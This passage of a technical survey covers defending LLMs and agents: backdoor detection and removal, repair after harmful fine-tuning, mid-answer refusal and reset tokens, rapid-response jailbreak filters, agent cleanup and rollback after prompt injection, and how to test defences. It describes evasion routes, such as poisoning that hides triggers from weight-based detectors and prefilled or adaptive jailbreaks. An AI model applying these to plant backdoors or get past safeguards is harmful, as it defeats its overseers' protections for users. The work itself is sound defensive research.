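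The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. Microsoft says that triggers with varied outputs, such as insecure code, are harder to reconstruct. The scanner also doesn't remove the backdoors it detects, and according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, the main recourse for a flagged model is to discard it.

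Phrases similar to a trigger do not always activate the hidden behaviour. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a search on a rebuilt sleeper agent ranked phrases close in meaning to the trigger first, but none of them set off the behaviour. An auditor would have had a strong hint about the trigger's subject but no working trigger.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a larger test in *ToxScreen*, with about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Three gradient-based searches never recovered the trigger. They found general jailbreaks instead, because many inputs can make a model comply and the search stops at the easiest. A much simpler method tried each candidate trigger on about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by success rate. It identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well.

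That success shows only that a defender can recognise a trigger, not find one, because Hughes and colleagues had put the real trigger in the pool along with about 24,000 random tokens. Trying 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million answers, and trying every pair of them would take about 86 billion. Some of the backdoors had no trigger phrase and instead made the model speak badly of a particular person whenever that person came up.

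### Reading the trigger from the weights

If the owner has the base model from which the suspect model came, the difference between the two sets of weights may reveal the trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measures how strongly this difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. A high score means little by itself, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever it teaches. The rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score $s_v$ with its scores in several clean fine-tuned models:

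$$z_v=\frac{s_v-\mu_v}{\sigma_v}$$

Here $\mu_v$ and $\sigma_v$ are the mean and standard deviation of token $v$'s score in the clean models. If a common token scores 9 and normally scores 8.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, its $z_v$ is 1. A rare token that scores 4 but normally scores 1, with the same standard deviation, has a $z_v$ of 6 and is much more suspicious.

The top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, and the method doesn't require running the suspect model. But an attacker who knows the method can penalize high scores during poisoning. The search failed on all eight models poisoned this way, while the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy didn't change. Khilar's experiments also cover only an artificial task and models with well under a billion parameters.

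The parts of a model that carry a trace of the trigger do not necessarily produce the backdoor behaviour. Khilar restored the original value of every weight that the method reads, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar result for models that change language after a trigger. Some internal features detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the behaviour, while turning off others suppressed it. Deleting whatever responds most to the trigger may therefore leave the backdoor intact.

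### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

Some newer methods remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) found that different triggers with the same purpose change a model's activations in similar directions. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity (where 1 means the same direction) was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and often 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types.

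To exploit this, the defender first plants a backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to refuse harmful requests that contain it. If the attacker's backdoor uses the same internal route from trigger to compliance, this training blocks it too. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B didn't refuse when the attacker's trigger was present. The last column gives the range of conversation scores on MT-Bench, out of 10.

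| Repair | Inserted string | Writing style | Sentence structure | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 93 | 78 | 5.0–5.3 |
| Ordinary refusal training | 58 | 88 | 24 | 5.3–5.4 |
| Pruning the smallest fine-tuned weights | 75 | 92 | 71 | 5.0–5.5 |
| BEEAR, from 2024 | 8 | 59 | 16 | 1.6–4.7 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1 | 7 | 2 | 5.2–5.4 |

Ordinary refusal training barely affected the style trigger, which fits the *Sleeper Agents* result. The dummy backdoor worked much better and did not visibly lower this model's scores, but Mistral-7B's scores fell from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2.

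The defender has to know what the attacker wanted the model to do, because a dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove one that made it answer harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues didn't test adaptive attacks, but they suggest an attacker might evade the method by making the trigger change the activations in an unusual direction.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested the idea on agents with backdoors that deleted files or transferred money. In 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, planting the second backdoor alone erased the first about 56% of the time. The original survived fully in about one experiment in seven. In others, the attacker's trigger set off the defender's new behaviour instead. Iwahana and colleagues did not see this erasure in their main tests, where the original backdoor still worked 62%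 to 94% of the time after the second was planted. Their two backdoors had the same purpose, so the model could learn the second without overwriting the first.

Training the agent to ignore the second trigger removed nearly all that remained of the original backdoor. The original attack's success rate ended below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. An attacker can make this defense harder by planting several backdoors at once. In that case, planting another backdoor on top erased only about 36% of them, although removing one whose trigger the defender knew also disabled 52 of 60 others.

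Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found that removing one backdoor can disable some others but not all. They planted eight backdoors in each model and removed one at a time. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the backdoor for German also disabled the one for French, as did removing the ones that changed text to capitals or lower case. But two backdoors that produced a fixed sentence survived nearly every removal aimed at the others. The same amount of training on clean text disabled none of the backdoors. That run lasted only 20 steps, so the result doesn't conflict with the slow fading that Souly and colleagues saw over 1,700 steps.

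Other recent methods leave similarly low attack success rates. A method in *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) also works through known backdoors and left average success rates of 2.9% to 5.9% on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The method in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) first finds the trigger, then retrains the model on 512 ordinary prompts, with the model itself as teacher. The mean success rate fell from 95% to 1%, and ordinary quality hardly changed. When an attacker tried to hide the trigger's effect on the model's first predictions, the backdoor's success rate fell from 82% to 6%. Khilar's attacker evaded a different detector without this loss, so how much evasion weakens a backdoor can depend on the detector.

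### Restoring safety after harmful fine-tuning

Repair after harmful fine-tuning is easier in one respect, because the owner usually still has the earlier, safe model. But restoring that model would also discard what the customer wanted it to learn. If the customer's data are available, the owner can remove the harmful examples, add examples of refusals and fine-tune the safe model again. If not, the owner has to separate the useful changes to the weights from the harmful ones.

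Renewed safety training trains the fine-tuned model on harmful requests paired with refusals, ideally mixed with task examples to prevent forgetting. Iwahana and colleagues' experiments include an accidental example of how quickly this can work. One of their Qwen2.5-7B models had started answering 23% of harmful requests even without a trigger, and planting the dummy backdoor raised this to 37%. Training on 200 refusals lowered it to 1%, while the MT-Bench score rose slightly from 5.2 to 5.3. MT-Bench doesn't measure over-refusal, which may also have increased.

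The simplest alternative is to merge the two models:

$$\theta=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{safe}}$$

With $\lambda=0.3$, every weight moves 30% of the way back to its value in the safe model. This undoes 30% of both the harmful and the useful changes.

Safe LoRA (2024) selectively removes changes made by LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that stores all its changes in small added matrices. It subtracts the weights of the untuned base model from those of the safe chat model to find the directions in which safety training moved the weights. In each layer where the fine-tuning change departs too far from these directions, Safe LoRA keeps only the part that lies along them. For example, if safety training moved the weights along the first of two axes and the fine-tuning change is (3, 4), Safe LoRA keeps (3, 0). The discarded part may be harmful, but it may also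 be something the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

Antidote, also from 2024, prunes the model after fine-tuning. It scores each weight by how much it contributes when the model processes harmful examples, then sets the highest-scoring weights to zero. The choice of weights matters, since removing the smallest weights regardless of their function had little effect in Iwahana and colleagues' table.

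| Method | Data needed | How it regains safety | What the task can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewed safety training | Harmful requests with refusals, plus task examples | Teaches refusal again | Skills missing from the new data; harmless requests refused |
| Safe LoRA | None, but both the base and the safe weights | Drops changes that depart from the safety directions | Task learning that lay in the same dropped part |
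| Antidote | A set of harmful examples | Zeroes the weights most active on them | Abilities that use the same weights |

Safe LoRA and Antidote both report safer models with little loss of performance on the customer's task. Both methods' results depend on a cut-off, and a stricter one removes more of the useful change along with the harmful. Renewed training is the natural first choice for an owner with good refusal data and enough computing power. Safe LoRA suits an owner who has neither, as long as the base model is available.

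### Why unlearned knowledge returns

Developers also use unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge that a model learned in pretraining. Brief retraining often restores this knowledge, as it does with erased concepts in image generators, because the unlearning suppressed the model's answers without deleting the knowledge behind them.

A simplified example shows why a little retraining can be enough to reverse unlearning. Suppose a model's knowledge of each fact contributes between 4 and 6 to the log-odds of the correct answer, and unlearning subtracts the same 8 from all of them. The probability of a correct answer is then between 2% and 12%, so the model appears not to know the facts. If an attacker retrains it on two of the facts until this shared reduction is gone, the probability returns to at least 98% for every fact, including those the attacker never supplied. If unlearning had removed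 the knowledge itself, the model would relearn only the two facts it was retrained on.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) retrains an unlearned model on some of the facts it was meant to forget, then tests it on others that can't be inferred from them. Most of the lost accuracy came back, so the unlearning methods tested had mainly hidden the information rather than removed it.

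Backdoors can leave similar traces after repair. When Huang and colleagues trained agents to recognise the defensive trigger and decline, the agents almost stopped taking the malicious action and still recognised the trigger 100% of the time. One repaired agent behaved normally on the attacker's trigger, but the researchers still found traces of it in the intermediate layers. Such traces are a reason to run the relapse test before putting a repaired model back into service, though they don't prove that the backdoor will return.

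### Protecting weights before release

A provider that hosts its model can use any of these repairs, withdraw the damaged version and screen the next customer's data. A developer that has released the weights can publish a corrected version, but can't recall the copies already downloaded or stop anyone from fine-tuning them. Developers therefore have to protect the weights before releasing them.

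TAR, a method from 2024 for tamper-resistant training, applies adversarial training to this problem:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_A\big[L_{\text{safe}}(A(\theta))\big]+\gamma\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

$A(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated fine-tuning attack, and $L_{\text{safe}}$ is high if the attacked model has regained the forbidden ability. Training searches for weights from which such attacks make little progress, and the second term preserves ordinary ability. Like adversarial training against input attacks, this method prepares the model only for attacks similar to those used in training. An independent test, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), found that modest changes to the attacker's training setup could defeat the protection.

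*Deep Ignorance* (2025), from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, instead filters dangerous biology out of the pretraining data. Because the model never learns the material, an attacker has to teach it from scratch rather than recover suppressed knowledge. In the developers' tests, filtered models resisted much longer fine-tuning than models protected after pretraining.

Filtering is therefore the better-founded of the two, but it has narrower uses. It can't help an existing model unless the developer retrains it from scratch, and it doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information in the prompt. It also doesn't protect against the loss of refusals in general, because many harmful requests, such as writing a threatening letter, require only knowledge that no developer would filter out.

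## Responding to a jailbreak or injection that succeeded

A successful jailbreak or prompt injection doesn't change the model's weights, so the operator doesn't need to repair them. The operator's options depend on how far the attack has gone. While the model is still writing a harmful answer, it can stop. Once the answer is out, the operator can only prevent the attack from working again. If an agent has acted on an injected instruction, the operator also has to find out what it did and undo as much as possible.

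### Teaching a model to turn back

Many chat models rarely stop once they have begun a harmful answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained models with their untrained base versions and found that safety training had mostly changed the first few tokens of a response. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is

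$$p_\theta(h\mid x)=p_\theta(h_1\mid x)\;p_\theta(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

where $h_1$ is the answer's first token and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Training can make the product tiny by shrinking only the first factor. An attacker who gets past the opening words then meets little resistance. With the first five tokens of a harmful answer already in place, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens in place, 57.0%.

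Ordinary training does little to teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. People don't naturally write answers that begin with harmful instructions and then refuse, and if a model always opens with a refusal, reinforcement learning has almost no harmful openings to penalise.

Qi, Panda and colleagues therefore made 256 recovery examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. Training shows the model the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer and teaches it to continue with the refusal:

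$$\min_\theta\;-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]-(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(a\mid u)\big]$$

Half the time $k$ is zero, so the model practises refusing from the start. Otherwise $k$ is a random number from 1 to 100. The second term pairs ordinary instructions $u$ with the original model's answers $a$, and $\alpha$ is 0.2.

After this training, the model continued harmfully only 2.8% of the time from five tokens and 4.5% from 40. On one test set, the success rate of optimised suffixes fell from 65.6% to a still high 19.0%. The model's win rate against an older reference model on ordinary instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

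The protection weakens as the harmful text gets longer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of Gemma-2-9B with this kind of training. With 500 harmful tokens already in place, the model refused to continue in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the test set. The untreated model almost never refused, but the trained one did much better at 40 tokens than at 500. The drop may occur because the original recipe never shows the model more than 100 harmful tokens. A staged form of preference training in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between tokens 20 and 100, but the measurements stop at token 128.

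Zhang, Estornell and colleagues describe a way to stop a harmful answer that is already long, without retraining the model. Every 100 tokens, their software copies the conversation, inserts the marker that opens an assistant's turn, and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. Models have learned to refuse right after that marker, so a model partway through a harmful answer often refuses in the copy, and the software then halts the original answer. Another version applies a linear probe to the activations at the marker. This version stopped nearly all harmful continuations on the open models tested, even 2,500 tokens in. With either version, up to 100 tokens can reach the user between checks unless the service holds them back.

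### Discarding the answer and starting again

Recovery examples teach the model to stop, but they leave the harmful opening in the answer. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) adds a special reset token to the model's vocabulary. When the model produces this token, the software returns only the text that follows it. The model can still read the discarded text while it writes the replacement, which may help it write a safer one.

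Training has two stages and uses 1,367 pairs of safe and unsafe responses, mixed with 12,260 pairs of ordinary ones. In the first stage, the model learns to follow the start of an unsafe response with the reset token and a safe response. The loss skips the unsafe part so that the model doesn't learn to produce it. The second stage uses DPO to train the model to prefer an unsafe start followed by a reset and a safe response over a complete unsafe response. It also trains the model to prefer a plain safe response over one that resets partway and turns unsafe, which discourages needless resets. Llama-3-8B reset on 0.2% of harmful test requests after the first stage and 49.9% after the second.

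The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer, with and without the reset token. Both versions of each model trained on the same data.

| Test | Gemma-2-2B, without | Gemma-2-2B, with | Llama-3-8B, without | Llama-3-8B, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 10.8 | 6.1 | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| Plain request, any of ten random samples | over 80 | 39 | 66 | 16 |
| Attacker writes the answer's opening words | 50.4 | 11.6 | 85.0 | 2.6 |
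| Optimised suffix | 77.0 | 32.0 | 62.5 | 16.5 |
| Fluent prompt refined by search | 82.0 | 60.0 | 84.0 | 37.0 |
| Suffix adapted to the defence | 82.0 | 27.5 | 73.0 | 21.0 |

The adaptive attack looks for a suffix that draws out a harmful answer and also keeps the reset token unlikely at every step. It used about four times the computation of a standard suffix attack, yet did worse on Gemma and only a little better on Llama. Zhang, Chi and colleagues conclude that resets are hard to suppress, but a weak search would give the same result, and the fluent prompts succeeded more often without any knowledge of the defence. The results also depend on the attacker being unable to type the reset token or change its probability, so they apply to hosted models and not to released weights.

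A less favourable outside comparison came from *MetaDefense* (2025), which tested the reset token on a model whose fine-tuning data included harmful examples. The token worked reasonably well against direct requests but failed much more often when the attack used an unfamiliar template.

On harmful requests, resetting made users wait about a second longer for the first word of the final answer and reduced the system's useful output by about 12%. Making the reset token slightly less likely avoided most of the delay and lost output, with little reduction in safety. The models almost never reset on ordinary requests. Conversation scores on MT-Bench rose from 6.68 to 7.12 for Llama and fell from 5.20 to 4.96 for Gemma.

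### Removing only the harmful passage

Starting again is wasteful if one offensive sentence appears after pages of good text. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) introduced BSAFE, which lets the model go back to any point and replace the unsafe part. BSAFE has to repeat the harmful passage before editing it, so *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler command that makes the software delete the last $X$ tokens.

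They build the training examples by inserting a harmful passage into a good answer, so they know how far back the model should go and how the answer should continue. They then train the model with reinforcement learning, using another language model as critic. The reward is 1 for a safe answer, −1 for an uncorrected violation, −0.5 for a needless deletion and −0.2 for a botched correction. Training took about 800 processor hours for each model.

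Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 27% of harmful requests from a collection of real chats before training and 1% after it. When an attacker placed harmful text in the middle of the answer, the rate fell from 81% to 3%. Sel and colleagues suggest that the model also learned to avoid writing harmful text at all. Their control gives this only limited support, because blocking the delete command in a similar test raised the trained model's rate from 1% to 18%, compared with 24% for the original model. A successful correction also earns the same reward as an answer that was safe throughout, so the model has little incentive to avoid writing the harmful passage.

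Sel and colleagues report that optimised suffixes succeeded 4.7% of the time on one test set and that the adaptive attack from the reset-token paper succeeded no more often. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the undefended model's results in this test exactly match those Qi, Panda and colleagues published earlier for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Sel and colleagues list no model beside the figures, and their other tests use newer models.

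None of these methods can recall text that has already reached the user. Deleting it from the screen doesn't help if the attacker's software has saved it. Sel and colleagues propose holding back a small buffer of recent tokens. If the service holds back 50 tokens and the model then deletes 120, the user has already received 70 of them. At 50 tokens a second, a 50-token buffer delays the text by one second. With the reset token, the service is safe only if it holds back the entire answer, because a reset can come at any point. That delay may be acceptable for the most dangerous subjects, but few users would want it in ordinary conversation.

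### Blocking the attack after seeing it once

If a harmful answer does get out, the operator can use the attack to train a filter against similar ones. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this with six kinds of jailbreak on three models. Their best method works as follows:

1. The operator notices a successful jailbreak.
2. A language model summarises the jailbreak's strategy and applies it to other harmful requests, producing up to 1,000 variants.
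3. A guard model trains on the variants and on ordinary harmless requests.
4. The operator adjusts the guard's threshold so that it refuses about as much as before.

After the guard had seen one example of each kind of attack, the average success rate of further attacks of those kinds fell by 99.6%. It fell by 93.6% for what Peng, Michael and colleagues call out-of-distribution attacks. These were variants of the same six strategies, such as the same trick with a different encoding, so the result doesn't show that the guard can stop a new kind of attack.

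Across both sets of attacks, the average success rate was 12% when the guard trained on the original example alone and 1.3% when it trained with 1,000 variants. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, but the harmless requests used for training and testing came from the same collection, which probably made the test easier.

The method does nothing until someone notices the attack. Suppose reviewers have a 5% chance of catching each successful use. On average, they will first catch the attack on its 20th success. If it succeeds 100 times a day and retraining takes six hours, it will work about 25 more times before the new filter is ready. An attacker who keeps the attack private and uses it only ten times has about a 60% chance of escaping notice. Peng, Michael and colleagues accept that the approach may be inadequate where a single answer could cause serious harm. It suits misuse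 that requires many exchanges, because the operator then has time to intervene.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow et al., 2025) tested filters on real requests and publicly shared jailbreaks from ten months of 2023. A filter trained only on the first month's data missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own classifications, without new human labels, reduced the overall miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. This works only while attacks change gradually, because a filter that misclassifies a new attack as harmless is then trained to repeat the error.

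To find new attacks, Piet and colleagues separate a suspected jailbreak from the request it carries, combine the jailbreak with other harmful questions and check whether a model answers them. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this method missed 4.1% of attacks, compared with 0.2% for a filter retrained weekly. But it found some unfamiliar attacks that the retrained filter missed, so it is useful for alerting human reviewers. The attackers in the test didn't adapt to either detector.

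*Test-Time Immunization* (2025) applies a similar idea to the model itself, storing each detected jailbreak with a refusal and training the model on the collection during use. Huang, Chang and colleagues say in *Rapid Poison* (2026) that Anthropic uses Rapid Response in production, but they found that attackers can corrupt its retrained filter through the samples the filter learns from. An operator should therefore test each new filter on a trusted set of harmless and harmful prompts before deploying it, and keep the previous version in case the new one fails.

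### Stopping an agent and clearing its memory

An agent that has followed an injected instruction may have changed files, sent messages or spent money. The operator should immediately stop the session and any background jobs or other agents it started. The logs may be the only record of what happened, so the operator should save them before cleaning anything up.

Stopping the agent doesn't help if it has already sent a password or access key to the attacker. The operator has to revoke every credential the agent could read, and do it at the service that issued the credential, because deleting the agent's copy leaves the attacker's copy valid.

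The injected instruction may also outlast the session. If the agent saved it as a note, the next session can load it and repeat the attack. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a complete cleanup has to cover the current context, the saved session history, long-term memory and the model server's cache, which stores intermediate results from text the model has already processed. The paper cites an audit in which leftover cache from an abandoned line of work changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the abandoned text was no longer in the prompt.

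Deleting a poisoned note doesn't reverse decisions the agent has already based on it. To find those decisions, the operator needs a record, made at the time, of which notes led to which actions. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) calls rollback the rarest capability among the systems it covers, and most of them can't trace such decisions. The operator also has to block the web page or email that carried the injection before restarting the agent, or the agent may read the same instruction again.

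### Reversing what the agent did

Removing messages from the conversation doesn't restore a deleted file or recall a request sent to another service. How much the operator can undo depends on the action and on any earlier preparations.

| Action | How to reverse it | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting a local file | Restore a snapshot | Later work that used the bad version |
| Creating a calendar event | Delete the event | Invitations that people have already read |
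| Making a payment | Request a refund | Fees, or money the recipient won't return |
| Publishing software | Withdraw the release | Copies that users have installed |
| Emailing private data | None | The recipient's copy |

Snapshots are the simplest tool. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that saves the affected file, setting or database entry before any destructive action. Emails and calls to outside services may be impossible to reverse, so the paper recommends human approval for irreversible ones. Another option is to hold outgoing actions in a queue until they pass a check, which reduced irreversible mistakes in an experiment that *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites.

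For tasks with many steps, some systems use compensating actions, such as a refund for a payment. *POLAR* (2026) describes two such systems. SagaLLM has a language model write a compensating action for each step when it plans the task, then runs these in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS gives an undo agent a list of the actions taken and reverses them if a measure of severity gets worse. POLAR's own method works out the recovery steps before anyone approves the action, so a reviewer can see in advance whether recovery is possible. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes classifying agent actions by reversibility.

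Compensating actions can fail. If each of 20 actions succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others, all 20 will succeed only about two-thirds of the time, so the operator has to check the result of each one.

Restoring an agent from a snapshot can cause new damage. If the agent made a payment after the snapshot, the restored agent has no record of it and may send a slightly reworded payment request, which the bank treats as new. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes ACRFence, which keeps a separate log of irreversible actions to prevent such repeats. ACRFence works only if someone has correctly marked those actions as irreversible, and its evidence consists of attack demonstrations and a prototype.

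The same difficulty arises when a connection fails after the agent sends a request but before it gets a reply. Retrying may duplicate the action, so the operator should first check what the service received. None of the recovery systems the paper compares removes the need for this check.

The attack on Cline's coding agent in February 2026, described earlier, involved an unauthorised software release. A developer can withdraw such a release and revoke the credentials behind it, but repairing the agent doesn't remove the software from users' computers. The developer has to tell those users which version to remove and which of their own passwords to change. If private data leaks, the operator also has to notify the people affected, and no rollback system can delete the leaked copies.

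## Testing whether a defence holds

Nobody can recall leaked data or a harmful answer, so a developer needs to know before release whether a defence works. A thorough test has seven steps:

1. Write down the threat model, including how many attempts the attacker gets. The result then applies to that attacker and not to a stronger one.
2. Attack the undefended model. This shows whether the attacks work at all, and how much of the resistance comes from the defence.
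3. Run static attacks. They are cheap and make it easy to compare defences. A high success rate is enough to reject a defence, but a low one shows only that it stops those particular attacks.
4. Run attacks adapted to the defence. A success proves that there is a weakness, but a failure may only mean that the attack was poor.
5. Pay people to attack it. They think of strategies that an automated search would miss, but they may give up sooner than a real attacker would.
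6. Compare the judge's verdicts with those of people who have read the full answers. This shows how wrong the attack success rate could be, at least for answers like those in the sample.
7. Count the harmless requests refused and the ordinary tasks completed. This shows what users lose, but only on the kinds of request tested.

Many jailbreak evaluations are narrow. Of the 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 20 measured jailbreaks by attack success rate alone.

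### What static attacks can show

RAISED, a training method against prompt injection, did very well under static attacks. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, have a frozen copy of the model write small tool-using tasks, solve them, and write injections to hide in the tools' output. A second copy then trains to minimise

$$\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_i\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid h'_i)\big)$$

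where $q_i$ is the frozen copy's next-token distribution without an injection, and $h'_i$ is the same text with or without one. The trained model should therefore behave as if the injection weren't there. Many of the tasks can be finished only by following a legitimate instruction in a tool's output, such as entering a code from the user's inbox. Dhouib and colleagues found that models with earlier defences sometimes stopped at such a step and asked the user to do it.

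On AgentDojo, RAISED cut the attack success rate for Gemma-4-12B from 39.5% to 1.0%. The share of user tasks completed under attack rose from 64.0% to 80.5%, while the share completed without an attack barely changed. SecAlign++, the training recipe behind Meta-SecAlign, was about as safe but reduced task completion without an attack by seven percentage points.

Two other results from the same paper show why task completion should be measured alongside the attack success rate. The detector PromptGuard 2 cut the attack success rate on Gemma to 16.1%, but the agent then finished only 42.9% of user tasks under attack, fewer than with no defence. On another model, doubling the length of SecAlign++ training lowered the attack success rate from 4.0% to 0.7%, but the model's score on a Python programming test fell from 64.6% to 13.4%.

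Static attacks are also a poor test of a defence when the undefended model already resists them. Only 5.8% succeeded against undefended Qwen3.8-27B. RAISED lowered that to 0.9%, but so did spotlighting, which only marks untrusted text in the prompt. On Gemma, where the attacks often worked, spotlighting didn't help at all. A developer who tested only on Qwen could conclude that the two defences were equally good.

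A defence can also work well on one model and badly on another. Xu and colleagues tested a system prompt that reminds the model to refuse harmful requests. It prevented 78% of PAIR's successful attacks on Llama-3-8B and 15% of those on Mistral-7B.

### When an adaptive attack finds nothing

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks broke 12 published defences, most of them with success rates above 90%. Dhouib and colleagues also tried an adaptive test, using PISmith, the trained attacker that Peng and colleagues had run against SecOPD. For most combinations of model and defence, PISmith's reward stayed at zero throughout. Dhouib and colleagues left the runs out of their results and claimed robustness for RAISED only against static attacks, because a failed optimisation run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

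An attacker trained with a method such as GRPO learns nothing when all its attempts earn the same reward. If one attempt in 10,000 would succeed, there is still about a 90% chance that the attacker sees no success in 1,000 attempts, even though the weakness is real and a luckier run could have built on it.

PISmith succeeded against Meta-SecAlign, so it can be a strong attack when it gets a signal. A search can also fail because of how a network is built. For example, Rawat and colleagues' search missed a backdoor in an enlarged GAN.

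Testers can check whether an attack is too weak to test a defence by running it on a control, either the undefended model or a version of the defence with a known weakness. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the real defence is little evidence that the defence holds. Testers can then strengthen the attack by giving the optimiser partial credit for near misses, or by starting it from attacks that already work on the undefended model. A failed attack is stronger evidence for the defence when the attack works well on the controls and a larger budget no longer improves it.

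### How many attempts the attacker gets

An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, and 95% in 300. A defence that stops 99% of attempts may therefore give little protection if attackers can easily retry. The reset token, for example, had much weaker results over ten tries.

This arithmetic can also exaggerate the danger, because some requests are much easier to jailbreak than others. If the 1% average came from one request in 100 that always works and 99 that never do, further attempts would not raise the success rate. If half the requests had a 2% chance per attempt and the other half had none, 100 attempts at each request would jailbreak about 43% of all requests. Testers therefore need to measure success at several numbers of attempts instead of calculating it from a single-attempt average.

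Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, found that in a search limited to three rounds of rewriting, the first round produced just over half of the successful attacks against two Anthropic models. Further attempts of the same kind produced fewer and fewer successes, although a different kind of attack might still have worked.

Some attacks are worth repeating because their results vary from run to run. Xu and colleagues ran each attack ten times on each of 12 questions and measured the standard deviation of the outcomes, which reaches its maximum of 0.5 when an attack succeeds half the time. The attack with the highest average success rate across models also had the highest standard deviation, 0.44. A low standard deviation doesn't necessarily mean an attack is effective, because an attack that always fails has a standard deviation of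 zero.

The number of attempts in a test limits how low a success rate a developer can claim. If $n$ independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 attempts without a success. Even at a 0.1% success rate, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

### How judges change the result

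An automated judge's errors can be larger than the effect being measured. Xu and colleagues compared several automated judges with human labels. The attack success rate from a simple yes-or-no judge was off by 11.66 percentage points, and the rate from Llama Guard by 8.33. A panel of models that discussed each answer was off by only 0.34 points, but used 18 times as many tokens as Llama Guard. A judge can get the overall rate nearly right and still misjudge individual answers, because false alarms and missed successes can cancel out.

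*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) shows how much a crude judge can distort a ranking. Niloy and Rahaman ran 250 harmful prompts on each of seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their first judge, which looked for standard refusal phrases, ranked Llama-3.1-8B as the most vulnerable model, at 40.8%. Their second judge, a language model that assessed the content of the answers, ranked it second least vulnerable, at 18.4%. When only the answers the second judge rated fully harmful are counted, Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of the seven, at 0.4%.

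Much of the first result came from mismatched apostrophes. The phrase list contained only straight ones, so refusals with curly apostrophes counted as successful attacks. At least 49 of Llama-3.1-8B's 102 supposed failures were such refusals, and removing them lowers its attack success rate to about 21%.

The second judge isn't reliable either. It was Phi-4, one of the seven models under test, so it graded its own answers. Niloy and Rahaman haven't validated it, and a non-expert who did a preliminary check found much less harm than Phi-4 did. They also didn't decide to count partly harmful answers until they had seen the results. The average success rate was 29.1% with those answers included and 2.6% without them.

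An answer's opening can also mislead judges. Franco read a sample of answers that the judges had unanimously rated harmful. About a fifth of them opened with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing, then supplied what the attacker wanted. A judge that looks only for refusal phrases would count some of these as safe, and so might a person who reads only the first lines.

### Comparing models

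A model's size and release date don't reliably predict how well it resists attacks, so testing is necessary. Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten models released up to 2025, and tested five defences on two of them. The attacks' average success rate ranged from 16.8% on OpenAI's o1-mini to 61.9% on Mistral-7B. Qwen3-235B, a newer and far larger model than Mistral-7B, was almost as vulnerable at 61.8%. Success rates also varied widely between attacks on the same model. On o1-mini, two attacks never worked and another worked 68.5% of the time.

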